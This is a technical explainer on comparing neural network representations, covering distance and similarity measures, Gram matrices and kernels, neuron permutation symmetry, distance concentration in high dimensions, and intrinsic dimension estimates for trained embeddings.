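# Comparing neural network representations: the limits of Euclidean distance, and kernel, Gaussian mixture and alignment methods

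## What is being compared when two representations are compared?

A neural network is a chain of mathematical functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. Researchers treat the many lists between the input (a photograph, say, or a search query) and the final output as the network's internal description of the input. People compare these lists for practical purposes, such as finding documents that match a query or spotting a defect in a sheet of steel, and for scientific ones, chiefly to find out whether two networks have learned the same thing.

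Representations are usually compared by the straight-line distance between two lists. One statistical weakness is that distances can become nearly equal when the lists are long. A more basic problem is that straight-line distance measures nothing useful between lists from two different networks, even when the lists are short. A network with two neurons is enough to show this once the basic quantities are defined.

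### From an input to a table of numbers

Consider a network that takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has one intermediate layer of two neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs with certain weights and then applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose training has produced these weights:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  output = 2h₁ − h₂

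The input (3, 1) gives h = (3, 4) and an output of 2. The pair (3, 4) is that input's *feature vector* (or activation vector), the list of d numbers that a chosen layer produces for one input. Here d is 2, but real layers are much wider. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) reports that most vectors used in web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 entries, and the largest in research have around 4,096.

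Running n inputs through the network and stacking their feature vectors gives an n-by-d table X, the layer's *representation* of those inputs. For three inputs, the columns h₁ and h₂ below are X:

| Input | (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B | (6, 2) | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| C | (4, −1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Each row of the matrix belongs to an input and each column to a neuron. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses the same layout. If a layer produces a grid of numbers for each input, as layers in image networks often do, researchers can flatten the grid into one long row.

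### Three tasks that share a vocabulary

Comparing **two inputs to one network** means comparing two rows of the same table. Retrieval and much anomaly detection work this way. In retrieval, a model turns the query and every document into one vector each, and the search returns the documents whose vectors score highest against the query's. The steel-inspection system in *When More References Hurt* (2026) cuts photographs into patches, runs them through DINOv2 (a general-purpose image network) and stores the feature vectors of patches known to be normal. It scores each new patch by its distance from the nearest stored vector. Two clean photographs supply 12,800 stored vectors, and the method works only if defective patches lie further from their nearest stored vector than clean patches do.

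When one network processes two different sets of inputs, the result is two tables with the same columns but different rows, and no row in one corresponds to a row in the other. The comparison is therefore between the shapes and positions of two clouds of points. Developers of image generators do this when they check generated pictures against real ones. Their standard score, the Fréchet distance, fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to each cloud and measures the gap between the two fits. Such a score can be misleading about individual pictures. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, examine a case where giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 more computing steps improved a score for individual images while the Fréchet distance to a reference set of photographs got worse.

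The same task arises when a deployed model meets data unlike its training data. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others with matching categories. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. They then tried to detect the shift from the feature vectors or the outputs computed from them, either by scoring each photograph separately or by testing a batch of 16, 32 or 64 photographs against a reference set. The batch tests generally did better, though the comparison is loose because the two kinds of detector were measured differently. Larger batches also gave better results, which makes sense because a slight displacement that is invisible in one point can be obvious in the average of 64. A detector that is poor on single inputs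 may therefore still be good at detecting shift in a batch.

When two networks receive the same inputs, their tables of representations share rows but differ in columns. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) gives several reasons to compare them, including to learn whether different models capture the same structures, whether knowledge can be transferred from one to the other, and whether a gap in performance comes from the representation or from the part of the network that reads it. Such comparisons also bear on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that networks grow more alike as they scale, even when one handles images and another text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the proposed endpoint as a shared statistical model of reality. *What Converges in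 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that it matters what exactly is supposed to converge; the answer depends on the measure used to compare the networks.

### Distance, angle and inner product

*Euclidean distance*, also called L2 distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two vectors' coordinates. The distance from A = (3, 4) to B = (6, 8) is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The distance from A to C = (4, 3) is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41.

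The *inner product* of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. For A and C it is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and for A and B it is 50. A vector's inner product with itself is its squared length, so A and C both have length √25 = 5, and B has length 10.

*Cosine similarity* divides the inner product of two vectors by both their lengths, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. A and C score 24/(5×5) = 0.96. A and B score 50/(5×10) = 1, the maximum, because B points in the same direction as A, although it is twice as long.

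The nearest neighbour of A is C by Euclidean distance but B by cosine similarity. The right measure depends on whether vector length carries information in the layer being studied, and no formula settles that in advance. Cosine similarity is a popular default for learned vectors, but it calls for caution. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, solved some simple linear models exactly and found that the resulting cosine similarities could be arbitrary and, for some models, were not even unique.

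The disagreement disappears if every vector has length 1, because half the squared Euclidean distance then equals one minus the inner product. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses this identity to score image patches. For example, dividing A and C by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Half their squared distance is 0.08 / 2 = 0.04, and one minus their inner product is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Weller and colleagues note that nearly all leading retrieval models use unit-length vectors. For those models, switching between Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and the inner product does not change how documents are ranked.

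### Gram matrices and kernels

The *Gram matrix* collects the inner products between all pairs of inputs in an n-by-n table. For A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 50 | 24 |
| B | 50 | 100 | 48 |
| C | 24 | 48 | 25 |

We can compute every Euclidean distance from the table. The squared distance from A to C is 25 + 25 − 2×24 = 2, as before. But individual neurons no longer appear in the table, which has one row and one column per input, however wide the layer was.

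A *kernel* generalises the inner product. *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) defines it as a function k(x, y) that equals the inner product of x and y after some map Φ has sent both vectors into another space, the feature space. One example is the squared inner product, k(x, y) = (x·y)², which gives 24² = 576 for A and C. The matching map for two-dimensional vectors is Φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²), which sends A to (9, 12√2, 16) and C to (16, 12√2, 9). The inner product of these two vectors is also 144 + 288 + 144 = 576.

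Computing 24² did not require the three-dimensional vectors. For some kernels the feature space has infinitely many dimensions, and computing the kernel directly is the only practical way to work in it. Any method that needs only inner products can use a kernel instead, and the Gram matrix then holds kernel values.

A similarity function k is a valid kernel only if, for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any weights c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i, j is never negative. This is because, if k is an inner product in some space and Φ maps inputs into that space, the sum is the squared length of the vector c₁Φ(x₁) + … + cₙΦ(xₙ), which can't be negative. Many functions meet this condition, and *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that different kernels correspond to different notions of similarity on the same data.

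### Covariance and principal component analysis

Gram matrices relate inputs to one another. *Covariance* relates neurons. Take four new feature vectors: (7, 6), (3, 2), (6, 3) and (4, 5). Their mean is (5, 4), and subtracting it leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The variance of a neuron is the average of its squared centred values, here (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5 for both neurons. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their centred values, (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5. It is positive because the neurons tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix is the d-by-d table with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. (In practice people usually divide by n − 1 instead of n, for reasons to do with estimating from samples.)

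*Principal component analysis*, or PCA, finds the directions in which the data vary most. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, describes it as a simple procedure that finds the direction of greatest variance, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to those already found, until the dimensions run out. In the example, the direction of greatest variance is the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2. The centred points fall at about 2.83, −2.83, 0 and 0 along it, so their variance is 4. The variance along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, is 1. Keeping only the diagonal would replace two numbers per input with one and preserve four fifths of the total variance.

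Shlens motivates PCA with a ball bouncing on a spring. Three cameras film the ball from odd angles, and each records two coordinates, so every moment yields six numbers even though the ball moves along a single line. PCA can find that line without anyone knowing beforehand where it is. It may do something similar for a layer with thousands of neurons whose activity varies in far fewer directions.

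Reducing dimensions with PCA relies on the assumption that directions of large variance are the ones that matter, which can be badly wrong. In the four-point example, (6, 3) and (4, 5) both project to 0 on the diagonal, so keeping only the diagonal removes the difference between those two inputs, even if that difference is what we need to know.

### Swapping two neurons

Return to the network with h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and build a second network in which the two neurons have traded places. The next layer has to trade its weights to match:

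h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁),  output = −h₁ + 2h₂

The output is the same sum in a different order, so the two networks agree on every possible input. Their feature vectors do not agree:

| Input | Old network | New network | Distance | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 1) | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 1.41 | 2 |
| B (6, 2) | (6, 8) | (8, 6) | 2.83 | 4 |
| C (4, −1) | (4, 3) | (3, 4) | 1.41 | 5 |
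| D (0, 10) | (0, 10) | (10, 0) | 14.14 | −10 |

Input D's vector moves by 14.14, which is more than its own length of 10. This is the largest possible distance between two vectors of that length after ReLU, because ReLU never produces negative numbers. The new vector for input A is identical to the old vector for input C, so the Euclidean distance between the networks' vectors is zero for these two different inputs but 1.41 for the same input.

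Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that even when two networks see the same inputs, there is no direct correspondence between their neurons. Reordering the neurons, which are the columns of X, should therefore count as no change, yet the distance between X and its reordered copy is zero only in very special cases. A layer of just ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, all of which compute the same function once the next layer is adjusted.

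If one network has two neurons in the layer and the other has three, the Euclidean distance is undefined, because (3, 4) cannot be subtracted from a vector with three entries. Padding the shorter vector with a zero makes the subtraction possible, but the order of the neurons is still arbitrary.

The Gram matrix does better. The inner product of A and C was 3×4 + 4×3 before the swap and is 4×3 + 3×4 after it, and the same goes for every other pair. Two Gram matrices for the same n inputs also have the same size whatever the widths of the layers. One can therefore compare how each network relates the inputs to one another and leave the neurons out of it. (The other main approach is to search for the best alignment of the two sets of neurons before measuring any distance.)

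The comparison still doesn't test whether two networks compute the same thing. Suppose we multiply the weight going into h₁ in the original network by 10 and change the weight coming out of it from 2 to 0.2. The output is unchanged, but A's feature vector becomes (30, 4), and the first entry of the Gram matrix rises from 25 to 916. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) catalogue such changes, including rescaling, duplicating and adding neurons. They built networks with more neurons than the task needs that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices.

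Klabunde and colleagues distinguish representational similarity from functional similarity, which concerns only outputs. If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But two networks can give identical outputs and still have very different representations.

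## Why do Euclidean distances lose contrast as dimension grows?

Feature vectors for two inputs to the same network list the same neurons in the same order, so the problem of swapped neurons does not arise. Euclidean distance then has a clear meaning, but it can still be nearly useless, because the distances between all pairs of points tend to become almost equal when the vectors have many dimensions. This is called *distance concentration*. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) treats it as one aspect of the "curse of dimensionality", alongside hubness, the tendency of a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of very many others.

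### Adding up many small terms

The squared distance between two vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate. Let x and y be independent draws from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, so that every coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference xᵢ − yᵢ then has variance 2, and its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Adding d such terms gives a squared distance with mean 2d and variance 8d. The mean grows in proportion to d, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d:

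| d | Mean squared distance | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5.7 | 71% |
| 64 | 128 | 22.6 | 18% |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 90.5 | 4.4% |
| 4,096 | 8,192 | 181 | 2.2% |

*PACE* (2026), a paper on tracing how cells develop, gives the same 1/√d rate for coordinates that are independent or only weakly dependent.

As dimension grows, the distances get larger but their absolute spread stays about the same. At d = 4,096 the distance (not squared) is about 90.5, with a standard deviation of about 1, and that standard deviation is about 1 in any high dimension. *Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025), a paper on clustering, derives the related result that the gap between the farthest and nearest neighbour tends to a constant that depends on the number of points and not on the dimension.

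The loss of contrast also has a geometric explanation. *SunBURST* (2026), a paper on Bayesian computation, points out that the length of a standard Gaussian vector is close to √d, with a spread of about 0.7 whatever the dimension. At d = 4,096, nearly every point therefore lies in a thin shell of radius 64 around the origin. Two independent directions in that space are almost perpendicular, since their cosine similarity has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1/64. Almost any two points thus form a right-angled triangle with the origin, with two sides of about 64, so the distance between the points is about 90.5. Switching to cosine similarity doesn't help here, because it concentrates too.

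### The theorem of Beyer and colleagues

Concentration does not require Gaussian data or even independent coordinates. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, proved it under a much weaker condition. Let D be the distance from a random query to a random data point, and keep the number of data points, n, fixed as the dimension grows. Suppose that for some power p > 0,

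Var(Dᵖ) / (E[Dᵖ])² → 0  as d → ∞.

Then for every ε > 0, however small, the probability that

D_max ≤ (1 + ε) · D_min

tends to 1, where D_max and D_min are the distances from the query to its farthest and nearest data points. In words, if the spread of the distances vanishes relative to their mean, the farthest point is almost surely within a factor 1 + ε of the nearest. In the Gaussian example with p = 2, the ratio in the condition is 8d/(2d)² = 2/d, which does tend to zero.

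The proof is short, and a slightly simplified version goes as follows.

1. Divide Dᵖ by its mean and call the result V. Then V has mean 1, and by assumption its variance tends to 0.
2. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that V differs from 1 by more than some amount t is at most Var(V)/t². For any fixed t, this tends to 0.
3. There are n data points and so n values of V. The probability that at least one of them strays by more than t is at most n times the bound in step 2. Since n is fixed, this also tends to 0.
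4. The largest and smallest of the n values therefore both tend to 1, and so does their ratio. That ratio is (D_max/D_min)ᵖ, and taking the p-th root finishes the proof.

The theorem gives no rate, so Beyer and colleagues ran simulations with a million data points and 1,000 queries. With independent uniform coordinates, the farthest point was roughly ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension. This ratio had fallen by six orders of magnitude by 10 dimensions, and was 4 by 20 dimensions. They concluded that the effect can set in with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. Most of the contrast is lost by then, but a ratio of 4 at 20 dimensions means the distances are still far from equal.

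Distances in their real data kept more contrast than in the worst simulations. The data were colour histograms of about 13,500 images, reduced to 64 dimensions. At least half the collection lay within three times the distance to the nearest neighbour for only 15% of the queries.

### Two classes in 4,096 dimensions

A simple example shows that distances can become nearly equal even when the data contain almost all the information needed to tell two groups apart.

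Suppose two classes of points in 4,096 dimensions are standard Gaussian clouds whose centres are 4 units apart. We can rotate the axes so that the centres differ only in the first coordinate.

For two points from the same class, the squared distance is 8,192 on average with a standard deviation of 181, as before. For two points from different classes, the average rises by 4² = 16, to 8,208. That increase is under a tenth of a standard deviation. Suppose we pick a query, one random point from its own class and one from the other class, and guess that the closer point is the one from the query's class. We would be right only about 53% of the time.

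Projecting every point onto the line that joins the two centres gives one number per point. Within each class these numbers follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the two means are 4 apart. If we split the line halfway between the centres, a point lands on the wrong side only when it falls more than 2 standard deviations from its own centre towards the other, which happens about 2.3% of the time.

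Both calculations use the same data, but Euclidean distance does badly because it gives all 4,096 coordinates equal weight. One coordinate contributes the 16 units that separate the classes, and the other 4,095 contribute random variation that swamps it. Once they are all added together, we can't recover the first coordinate from the sum.

The 2.3% error rate holds only if we know where the centres are. If we estimate them from labelled examples, the error is about 5% with 1,000 examples per class and about 21% with 100, because the estimated line points partly in irrelevant directions. Spectral methods can find the line without labels, given enough data. High dimension therefore makes projection less accurate too, but more examples reduce that error, whereas they don't change the distance between a given pair of points.

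For the average squared distances to differ by three standard deviations, the centres would need to be about 23 units apart. This required separation grows with the fourth root of the dimension d. Projecting onto the true line through the centres gives 2.3% error at a separation of only 4 units, in any dimension.

### Relative contrast

The theorem concerns a limit, but a real dataset has a fixed dimension and size. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (He, Kumar and Chang, 2012) introduced a measure of contrast for this setting. It is called *relative contrast* and is defined as the mean distance from a query to the data divided by the distance to its nearest neighbour, with both distances averaged over queries before dividing. A value near 1 means the nearest neighbour is hardly closer than a random point.

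They also derived an approximation for independent coordinates. For Euclidean distance in high dimensions it reduces to

C ≈ 1 / √(1 − zσ′).

Here σ′ is the standard deviation of the squared distance divided by its mean. For a dataset of n points, z is chosen so that we expect just one of n Gaussian draws to fall more than z standard deviations below the mean. For a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, σ′ is 0.022. With 10,000 data points, z is 3.72 and the relative contrast is about 1.04.

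A larger dataset increases contrast because it is more likely to contain a close point. He et al. show that contrast grows without limit as the number of points n increases, which is consistent with Beyer's theorem because the theorem keeps n fixed. But the growth is very slow in high dimensions. In the example, going from a million points to a billion raises the contrast only from 1.06 to 1.07.

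Low contrast alone doesn't prove that the nearest neighbour is meaningless. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) comes close to claiming that it does, arguing that when contrast collapses, search results become highly sensitive to noise and small perturbations. That risk is real. But if we add a million to every squared distance in a dataset, relative contrast falls almost to 1 while every query keeps the same neighbours in the same order. The usefulness of distance depends on how large the meaningful differences are compared with the meaningless ones. In the two-class example they are 16 and 181, and that comparison explains the failure of distance better than the contrast of 1.04 does.

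### Would another distance do better?

Euclidean distance squares the coordinate differences, which gives the largest ones extra weight. A smaller power reduces this effect. The Lₚ distance raises each absolute difference to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Euclidean distance is L₂, and L₁, the sum of absolute differences, is also called Manhattan distance. Powers below 1 give fractional norms, which are not true distances because a detour through a third point can be shorter than the direct route.

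Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, argued for L1 over L2, and for fractional norms (p < 1) over both. They showed that under the Lp norm in d dimensions, the gap between the distances to the farthest and nearest points scales as d^(1/p − 1/2). The gap grows as √d for L1, stays bounded for L2, and shrinks towards zero for L3 and above. In their tests on artificial data with six clusters in 20 dimensions, k-means clustering put about 99% of points in the right cluster with p = 0.3, against 89% with Euclidean distance. On several real classification datasets, a point's nearest neighbours belonged to its own class more often when p was small.

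However, their own theorems limit how much this can achieve. The distances themselves also grow faster for small p, in proportion to d^(1/p). Aggarwal and colleagues measure contrast as the farthest distance minus the nearest, divided by the nearest, which differs from He's definition. For two uniformly distributed points, with distances measured from the origin, they found that this contrast approaches

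C / √(d(2p + 1)),

where C is a constant. It falls as 1/√d for every p. Going from L2 to L1 multiplies it by √(5/3), or about 1.3. Even letting p shrink towards zero multiplies it by only √5, which is worth the same as cutting the dimension to a fifth. By this formula, 4,096 dimensions would behave like about 820.

Later work has mostly not supported using a smaller p as a remedy. Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse of dimensionality*, tested eight values of p on 37 classification problems with between 4 and 5,000 features, classifying each point by its 11 nearest neighbours. On random data, smaller p gave higher contrast, as Aggarwal and colleagues had found. But higher contrast did not mean better classification, and L0.01 was among the worst performers. L0.5, L1 and L2 were statistically indistinguishable in all nine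 comparisons that corrected for testing many norms at once.

I would not take this as proof that L1 and L2 are equally good, though.

When Mirkes and colleagues compared L1 and L2 directly, without that correction, L1 did slightly better in seven of nine comparisons at the usual 5% significance level. L1 plausibly has a small advantage, but using it does not prevent distances from concentrating.

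In *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025) explain why changing p has so little effect. They assume that coordinates are independent and identically distributed, without very heavy tails or too much probability close to zero. Under these assumptions, the chance that a vector's length differs from its typical value by at least a given percentage falls exponentially with dimension, and the same bound holds for every permitted value of p. For points spread uniformly over a cube, for example, the chance of exceeding the typical length by 20% or more is at most 2.3% in 200 dimensions and at most about 6 in a billion in 1,000 dimensions, whatever the value of p.

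There is an exception when coordinates are exactly zero with some positive probability. A very small p then amounts to counting the non-zero coordinates, and this count varies from vector to vector. This could matter for neural networks because ReLU produces exact zeros. But when Tyukin and colleagues replaced the zeros with 0.001 in simulations, concentration returned. They also warn that when there are many more points than dimensions, large groups of points must share the same count, so the lengths bunch together in a different way.

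### When distances keep their contrast

This loss of contrast depends on the spread of the distances vanishing relative to their mean. Beyer and colleagues describe two cases in which the data don't meet this condition.

One exception is clustered data in which the query is sure to fall inside a cluster. Points in that cluster are then clearly closer to the query than the rest, although their distances to it are hard to tell apart. The clusters have to be far enough apart, and the two classes in the example above are not. If the query falls outside every cluster, the clusters can become nearly equidistant from it.

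Contrast can also survive when dimensions depend strongly on each other. If all coordinates of a point are equal, the data lie on a diagonal line, and adding coordinates doesn't change which points are nearest to each other. Beyer and colleagues also generated points on a two-dimensional plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, and contrast stayed about as high as in one or two dimensions. But correlation alone is not enough to preserve contrast. In another simulation, each coordinate was a fresh random number plus half the previous coordinate, so every coordinate correlated with every other. Contrast disappeared almost exactly as fast as with independent coordinates.

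What kind of dependence is enough, then? Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful: A Converse Theorem and Implications*, approached this by proving Beyer's theorem in the opposite direction. If the farthest and nearest distances converge, and the sample is large enough for the mean to lie between them, then the relative variance must tend to zero. It follows that if the relative variance does not vanish, neither does the contrast. (Strictly, the last step of their proof needs an extra condition, because very rare, very large distances can keep the variance up while all typical distances converge.)

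They then applied the result to latent variable models, in which a few hidden quantities drive many observed features. With one hidden variable y, each feature is

xᵢ = aᵢy + noise,

where aᵢ sets how strongly the feature depends on y. Suppose y and the noise are standard Gaussians, and that aᵢ is 1 for a fraction r of the features and 0 for the others. Their formula for the relative variance of the squared length then becomes, in the limit of many features,

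2 / (1 + 1/r)².

If every feature depends on y, this is 0.5. If one in ten does, it is about 0.017, which is small but still about 34 times the 2/d = 0.0005 for 4,096 independent coordinates. More importantly, it stays at 0.017 however many features we add, as long as one in ten still depends on y. If the number of features that depend on y stays fixed while the total grows, r and the contrast both tend to zero.

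Euclidean distance fails in the two-class example because the separation between the centres stays fixed at 4 while every new coordinate adds noise. If the class means instead differed by 0.5 in every coordinate, the centres would be 0.5 × 64 = 32 units apart in 4,096 dimensions. The average squared distance between classes would rise by 1,024, or more than five standard deviations, and ordinary Euclidean distance would separate the classes well.

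Durrant and Kabán also compared real datasets. In a set of 25 gene-expression samples with 9,857 measurements each, every sample had half of the others within 1.3 times the distance to its nearest neighbour. Earlier work had found this dataset exceptionally hard to classify. Distances between text documents were much more spread out, even in a collection with 13,649 word features. Durrant and Kabán suggest that gene data contain many irrelevant measurements while text contains few irrelevant words. This may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. He and colleagues found that larger datasets and sparser vectors both raise contrast, and the largest text collection had 1,740 documents. Word counts are also very sparse, since most documents use only a small part of the vocabulary.

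Measurements by He and colleagues give a better idea of how much dependence between coordinates can raise contrast in dense data. They used 95,000 GIST vectors, which are hand-designed summaries of images with 384 numbers each. For a dataset of this size and dimension with independent Gaussian coordinates, their approximation would give a relative contrast of about 1.2, but the measured value was 1.78. The first 71 principal components held 85% of the variance, and when they used 71 as the dimension in their formula, it predicted 1.87.

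## Do the features of trained networks lose contrast in this way?

The features of trained networks mostly do not lose contrast in this way, at least not as much as theory predicts for independent coordinates. The neurons of a trained network depend strongly on one another, and distances between feature vectors keep a good deal of contrast even when the vectors have hundreds of entries. But when these distances are used to list each input's nearest neighbours, a few inputs often appear in a great many lists while many appear in none.

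### Contrast in text and image embeddings

An embedding is a feature vector that a model produces for searching or comparing inputs. In *Exploring the Meaningfulness of Nearest Neighbor Search in High-Dimensional Space*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured relative contrast for embeddings and for random vectors. Each random set held a million Gaussian vectors, and the sets ranged from 16 to 4,096 dimensions. They used two small language models to embed six text collections of roughly 860,000 to 5.3 million items, including news articles and Wikipedia summaries. One model produced vectors with 384 dimensions, and the other, a version of BERT, produced vectors with 768. They embedded two photograph collections with CLIP, which produced vectors with 512 dimensions.

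Contrast in the random sets fell from almost 3 at 16 dimensions to nearly 1 by 512 to 768 dimensions. For the BERT embeddings it stayed between 1.75 and 2.05. The approximation of He and colleagues gives a contrast of only about 1.15 for a million independent Gaussian points in 768 dimensions. A million independent points would match the contrast of the BERT embeddings only at about 30 to 45 dimensions.

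Chen and colleagues also widened the text embeddings to as many as 12,288 entries and found that contrast fluctuated without steadily declining. However, neither model produces vectors that long. The researchers froze each model and trained only one added layer, which converts the model's 384 or 768 numbers into the desired number, so every 12,288-entry vector is a function of at most 768 numbers. The experiment shows that redundant coordinates do little harm to contrast, but we can't infer from it how a model that learned 12,288 features from the start would behave. The researchers did not vary the width of the image embeddings, which would have required retraining the model.

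Near-duplicates may inflate the text figures too. Relative contrast depends on the single nearest neighbour, and a large collection of web questions probably contains many pairs that differ by a word or two, whereas the random sets contain none.

When Chen and colleagues tried L1, Euclidean and angular distance, the contrast values changed but the ranking of the datasets stayed mostly the same. This agrees with the earlier evidence that changing the power p is a poor remedy for lost contrast.

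Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) also measured contrast, in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*. They used ColBERT, a search model that represents each text as a set of vectors instead of a single one. For every query vector in five standard search collections, they divided the farthest distance by the nearest. The lowest ratio in each collection ranged from 1.91 to 2.59. A million independent Gaussian points in 768 dimensions, the width they give for ColBERT, would typically produce a ratio of about 1.2.

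### Intrinsic dimension

The usual explanation for this surviving contrast is that the vectors vary in far fewer directions than they have entries. The number of independent directions in which data vary is their *intrinsic dimension*. A train's position on a winding track has three coordinates, but the distance along the track is enough to specify it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1.

PCA would overcount the dimensions here, because a curved track spreads over several straight directions. Most estimators for neural networks use distances between near neighbours instead. Let T₁ and T₂ be the distances from a point to its first and second nearest neighbours, and suppose the data have intrinsic dimension m and roughly constant density nearby. Given T₂, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius T₂ around the point. A ball's volume grows as the mth power of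 its radius, so the chance that the first neighbour lies within T₂/t of the point is 1/tᵐ. Therefore ln(T₂/T₁) averages 1/m.

The TwoNN estimator averages this logarithm over the data and inverts it. If the average is 0.05, which corresponds to a second neighbour about 5% further away than the first, the estimate is 20. If it is 0.69, which corresponds to a second neighbour twice as far away, the estimate is about 1.4. TwoNN is a special case of a maximum likelihood estimator that uses k neighbours, which Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give as

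m̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ ln(Tₖ(x)/Tᵢ(x)) ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs over i = 1, …, k − 1. A high estimate thus means that near neighbours are hardly nearer than slightly more distant ones, which is a local version of low contrast. Chen and colleagues compared relative contrast with a local measure of intrinsic dimension on 25 datasets and found that the two behaved almost identically.

Estimates of intrinsic dimensionality for trained networks tend to be low. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018) estimated 16 for the 512-entry vectors of SphereFace, a face-recognition network, and 19 for the 512-entry image vectors of a ResNet. Gong and colleagues then trained another network to compress the vectors to those sizes. With 19 numbers per image, classification accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories was 77.0%, against 83.4% with all 512. Face recognition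 lost more accuracy, with the share of true matches accepted falling from 71.26% to 59.75% at a setting that wrongly accepts 0.1% of non-matching pairs. Most of the useful information survives, but the loss suggests that either the estimates are somewhat too low or the compression was imperfect.

Low intrinsic dimension can't be the whole reason that search works. Lakshman and colleagues cite estimates of 20 to 60 for transformer models and show that 32 dimensions are already enough to impair search. They searched databases of a million vectors with HNSW and IVF, two popular methods that save time by not comparing the query with every vector. Both methods missed more of the true ten nearest neighbours as dimension grew when the coordinates were independent Gaussians, but search quality held up when the vectors belonged to five clusters. Clustering was also one of Beyer's exceptions to concentration,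 and real embeddings presumably benefit from it.

### Why the estimates rise and fall from layer to layer

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to each layer of several image networks. As Schulte and Rügamer recount, the estimates rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, and most studies since then have found the same pattern in other architectures. Researchers often took the pattern as a sign that abstract features were emerging.

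Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true intrinsic dimension can't rise. Their proof uses the Lipschitz property of nearly every standard layer, which means that the layer stretches distances by at most a fixed factor L.

1. The *pointwise dimension* at x describes how fast the probability of landing within distance r of x falls as r shrinks. In m dimensions it falls as rᵐ.
2. A Lipschitz layer f sends every point within r/L of x to a point within r of f(x). The ball of radius r around f(x) therefore holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius r/L around x.
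3. Dividing r by a constant doesn't affect the exponent m. The probability around f(x) thus falls no faster than the probability around x did, and the dimension at f(x) is no higher.

Yet the estimates do rise. Schulte and Rügamer gave 10,000 Wikipedia passages to three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and found an early increase in each. They also found one in image networks, even when they analysed one category of picture at a time. The estimators are known to come out too low in high dimensions, but a constant bias would preserve the direction of change. The direction is not preserved, so the estimates can't be tracking the true dimension from layer to layer.

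Stretching can cause this. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that if we multiply one coordinate of a surface by a large factor, the measured dimension becomes one, whatever the surface's true dimension. If 1,000 points are scattered over a strip 1 unit wide and 10,000 units long, neighbours are typically several units apart along the strip, so the data look like a line. A layer that shrinks the long direction makes the second dimension detectable, so the estimate rises even though the true dimension has not changed.

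For language models, the true dimension under the formal definition is zero in every layer, because the inputs are finite strings from a finite vocabulary and a countable set of points has dimension zero. This has limited bearing on contrast. The formal definition concerns the limit as distances shrink to zero, while search and clustering work at the distances between actual data points, which the estimators also use. A TwoNN value of 20 can be a fair summary of how neighbour distances compare even if no 20-dimensional surface exists.

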